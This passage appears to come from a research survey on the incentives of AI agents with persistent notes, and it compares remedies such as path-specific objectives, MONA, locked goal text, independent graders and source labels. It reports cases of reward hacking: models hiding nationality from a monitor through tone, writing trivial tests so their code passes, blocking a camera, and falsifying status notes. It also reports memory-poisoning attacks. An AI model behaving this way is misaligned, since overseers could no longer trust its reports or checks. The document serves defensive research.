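In one of the paper's examples, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or a short path for a reward of 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective plans as if the person will stay there, so it takes the long path. If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. Similarly, a path-specific objective removes only session 1's reason to change the store, and session 2 can still use whatever it finds there.

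If we treat the whole store as delicate, session 1 has no reason to write even an honest note, and session 2's success rate in the server example may fall from 1 to 0.5. If we treat only the goal text as delicate, both useful and misleading notes keep their value. Exaggerating a risk of 0.3 still gains 1.3 when the reader's threshold is too high. No choice of arrows can separate honest notes from misleading ones, because both affect utility along the same path through session 2's choice.

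A path-specific objective also depends on a correct graph. If the modeller omits code comments from the graph, session 1 can put the exaggerated risk in a comment, and session 2 will read it as part of $O_2$. Farquhar and colleagues list finding the right graph among the method's main difficulties. Another is that experiments alone cannot generally identify path-specific effects over several steps, although simulations can. A text store should be easier to handle than a person's beliefs, because the developer can replace the file with one from a default run before session 2 starts.

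Even with the right graph, removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the agent's unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability, and their simulated news recommender did not meet it. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time, but did not stop it, because the simulated users came to prefer whatever they saw. Notes files don't seem to be stable either. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, notes about harmless chores led later sessions to skip safety checks, although the tasks gave the writer of the notes nothing to gain from this.

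### Short-horizon reward with a judge's approval

If session 1 gets no credit for what happens through the store, it needs some other reason to write good notes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, supply one by adding a judge's approval to a short-sighted objective. Training credits each step with only its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval reward $r^A$, which is the judge's estimate of how useful the step will be later:

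$$r_{\mathrm{MONA}} = r^I + r^A.$$

In the two-session diagram, an approval node with an arrow from $W_1$ replaces session 2's utility in session 1's objective. The paper proves that the agent then has no control incentive on later states or rewards. It still has an incentive on the approval, so it may try to fool the judge.

Two of the paper's three experiments closely resemble a notes file, because the model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) writes text in one step and depends on it in the next. In the first, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. By design, the correct decision always agreed with nationality but agreed with cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

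Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through tone. Given the same finances, it described a Welsh applicant's position favourably and an English applicant's with doubt. Changing only the nationality in the applications sharply reduced the model's performance. With MONA, the change made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

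In the second experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its second reward depended on how many of those tests the program passed. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high even though its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. MONA produced better programs, with a lower measured reward. The researchers prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

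The third experiment used a simple grid in which an agent could collect a reward twice by blocking a camera. The agent with a one-step horizon did not learn to do this, while agents with longer horizons did. Very noisy approval made the one-step agent less reliable at its task, but agents with some intermediate horizons still performed well without tampering.

The protection fails if approval depends on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, approval came from running a frozen model on the summary and scoring its decision, and the model being trained again learned to convey nationality. *Memory-R1* trains its memory writer similarly, by scoring a frozen model's answers.

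A judge who predicts outcomes too well can also recreate the problem. In the shipping example, rewarding accuracy removes the gain from exaggeration, but a judge who correctly predicts that the reader will ignore "0.3" and respond to "0.6" would approve the exaggeration. Approval therefore has to depend on whether the note is accurate and relevant, not only on what the next session will do with it.

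An agent trained with MONA won't learn to write notes whose value the judge can't see, such as a cryptic abbreviation that happens to help in later sessions. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss of performance and think that current systems probably don't need MONA. They also warn that a model might still pursue multi-step plans for reasons that don't come from this training.

### Goal text that the agent can read but not write

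Making the goal text read-only deletes the arrow $W_1 \rightarrow G_2$. Developers can do this in Letta by locking blocks of the prompt. The agent in session 1 can then no longer replace a hard goal with an easy one, though it may still influence the text through the user, for example by arguing against a planned change. The agent also can no longer update an outdated goal or record that the user has changed their mind, so a person has to make those edits.

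More seriously, the agent can still write rules among its facts. Tallam's experiment gives some idea of the effect. An agent got its original self-description back but kept its memory, and a judge model rated how well its answers fitted the description at 3.6, compared with 7.0 for the original agent. This score has the same limitation as the experiment's other results, so it doesn't show that the temporary edit caused the mismatch.

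Experiments by Liang and colleagues are better evidence that notes can outweigh fixed instructions. Their system prompt included an instruction to check with the user when warranted, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually skipped the required check when it had its own notes. Locking the goal text preserves its wording but does not determine how much weight the agent gives it in session 2.

### Graders that do not read the agent's reports

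In the status note example, session 1 gained by always writing "repaired" because the grader read the note. If the grader runs its own test instead, the arrow from the note to the grader's reward disappears. Let $v$ be the value of session 2's work. An honest note then yields $0.6 + v$ in total and a false one yields $0.6 + 0.6v$, so falsifying the note loses $0.4v$. If the agent falsifies the note but records the truth in a private file, it gets the same payoff as with an honest note, so it gains nothing by maintaining two files.

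The grader loses some information that only the agent can provide, such as why the agent rejected a simpler repair. Independent checks may also be slow or expensive.

A grader usually can't ignore everything the agent writes, because that includes the work being graded. In the second MONA experiment, the tests were part of the work and were also used to measure it. A workable rule is for the grader to examine the work without relying on the agent's claims about it, and to use at least some tests that the agent did not write.

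A log that the agent can't edit would help. Everitt and colleagues show that a reward function with access to the full history of actions and observations can in principle avoid this kind of tampering, provided that some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The function rewards only that policy. They concede that programming the policy directly would usually be easier. They also doubt that isolating the reward process will always work, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around the isolation.

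### Notes that record their source and scope

Labelling a note with its source, or with when it applies, does not remove the path from the memory store to the later action. If the scaffold only shows the label, the agent in session 2 has more information but may ignore it. A scaffold that enforces the label can withhold the note or block an action that relies on it.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared the two approaches on six models. Each model worked through simulated back-office sessions in which outside documents contained 150 planted items, such as a false bank account for a supplier. Under enforcement, the scaffold asked the user to confirm before an action used outside information. The simulated user approved one bad request in ten. The middle columns of the table show the percentage of planted items that later caused a wrong action. The last three columns show the percentage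 of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user when there was no attack.

| Model | Attacks, no labels | Attacks, labels shown | Attacks, labels enforced | Completed, no labels | Completed, labels shown | Completed, labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 | 95 | 82 | 86 |
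| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 | 98 | 90 | 86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70 | 86 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 89 | 75 | 86 |

Labels alone were nearly sufficient for four models, but Llama 4 Maverick largely ignored them. Labels often led to more repeated questions than enforcement did, because the system merged old entries. After a merge, the user's own statements could inherit an untrusted label and expire, so models that respected labels asked for the information again. The enforced version kept trusted and untrusted entries apart. A keyword filter on writes had no effect on any model's results, because the text that persisted was the model's own note. The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

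*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses finer labels to avoid discarding useful information. It ranks claims by how strongly they bind the agent, from descriptions, through attributes, preferences and rules, to permissions. A claim from a web page can serve only as a description, even if it is worded as a permission. Across four models, attacks succeeded in 1.5–6.2% of cases, compared with 11–50% without a defence. The agent still recalled 83–86% of what users had explicitly asked it to remember. A stricter system, TMA-NM, blocked attacks about as well but recalled less than 10%.

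Neither study tested lessons that an agent draws from harmless work, and their labels would probably miss many of them. For example, a user might say "you don't need to keep asking me" during a clean-up. The source is genuine and trusted, and SAFE-Mem's scope label records which person a claim covers but not which task. If the agent stored that permission directly from the user's words, the label would not stop the agent from applying it to a payment run.

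Liang and colleagues propose three safeguards against this failure but did not test them:

- training models to record the task, the occasion and who gave a permission
- having the scaffold store each memory's scope and ask the user before a remembered preference authorises an irreversible action
- training models to treat remembered preferences as evidence, not instructions, when the stakes are high

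Their data suggest that better notes would help some models but not solve the problem. In one test, they put a profile of unrelated facts in the memory file before the agent wrote its note. As the profile grew longer, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules, and its rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. Notes that still contained a standing rule were about as harmful as before. Three other Claude models showed no comparable improvement.

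A raw transcript records the source and circumstances of every instruction, so it gives a rough idea of what complete labels might achieve. Replacing notes with transcripts more than halved Sonnet 4.6's unsafe actions on everyday tasks but had no effect on Opus 4.8's. Liang and colleagues recommend judging any safeguard by the agent's later behaviour as well as the text of its notes, because narrowly worded notes also led to unsafe actions.

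Having the agent ask the user before irreversible actions looks more promising, because it doesn't depend on how session 2 interprets the note. In the earlier example, the note avoided 20 interruptions, saving 0.1 each, but created a 79% chance that a faulty payment run would go out unchecked, losing 50. If five of those interruptions concern irreversible actions, the safeguard reduces the saving from 2 to 1.5. If the user approves one bad request in ten, it also reduces the expected loss from 39.5 to 3.95. The scaffold must recognise which actions are irreversible, and users who see too many requests may stop reading them.

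### The remedies compared

A developer can combine several remedies, since no single one removes every incentive and keeps all the benefits of memory. For example, they could lock the goal text, use a judge to reward accurate notes, and have the grader run its own tests.

| Remedy | Reason to edit or protect the goal text | Reason to steer session 2 through facts | Reason to mislead a grader | Main loss |
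|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-ignoring objective | Removed, if the goal text affects the world only through the agent and scores only the state of the world | Remains if session 2 reads or decides badly | Remains | The agent neglects the goal file and may write notes for the wrong task |
| Scoring by the goal a safe policy would have left | Only to match the text that policy would have left | Remains | Remains | The agent may resist genuine corrections |
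| Path-specific objective, goal text only | Removed, if the graph is correct | Remains | Remains | As for the two objectives above, depending on the default text |
| Path-specific objective, whole store | Removed, if the graph is correct | Removed, if the graph is correct | Removed for reports in the store | The agent has no reason to write useful notes |
| Short horizon with approval | Removed, if approval ignores outcomes | Removed, if approval ignores outcomes | Remains, and extends to the judge | Notes whose value the judge can't see |
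| Read-only goal text | Only through the user | Remains, including rules written as facts | Remains | The agent can't update its goal |
| Grader ignores the agent's reports | Remains | Remains | Removed for reports, but not for the work itself | Slower checks and less information |
| Labels shown to session 2 | Remains | Weaker if the model heeds them | Remains | More questions to the user |
| Labels enforced by the scaffold | Remains | Weaker for the notes and actions they cover | Remains | Confirmation requests and some lost information |
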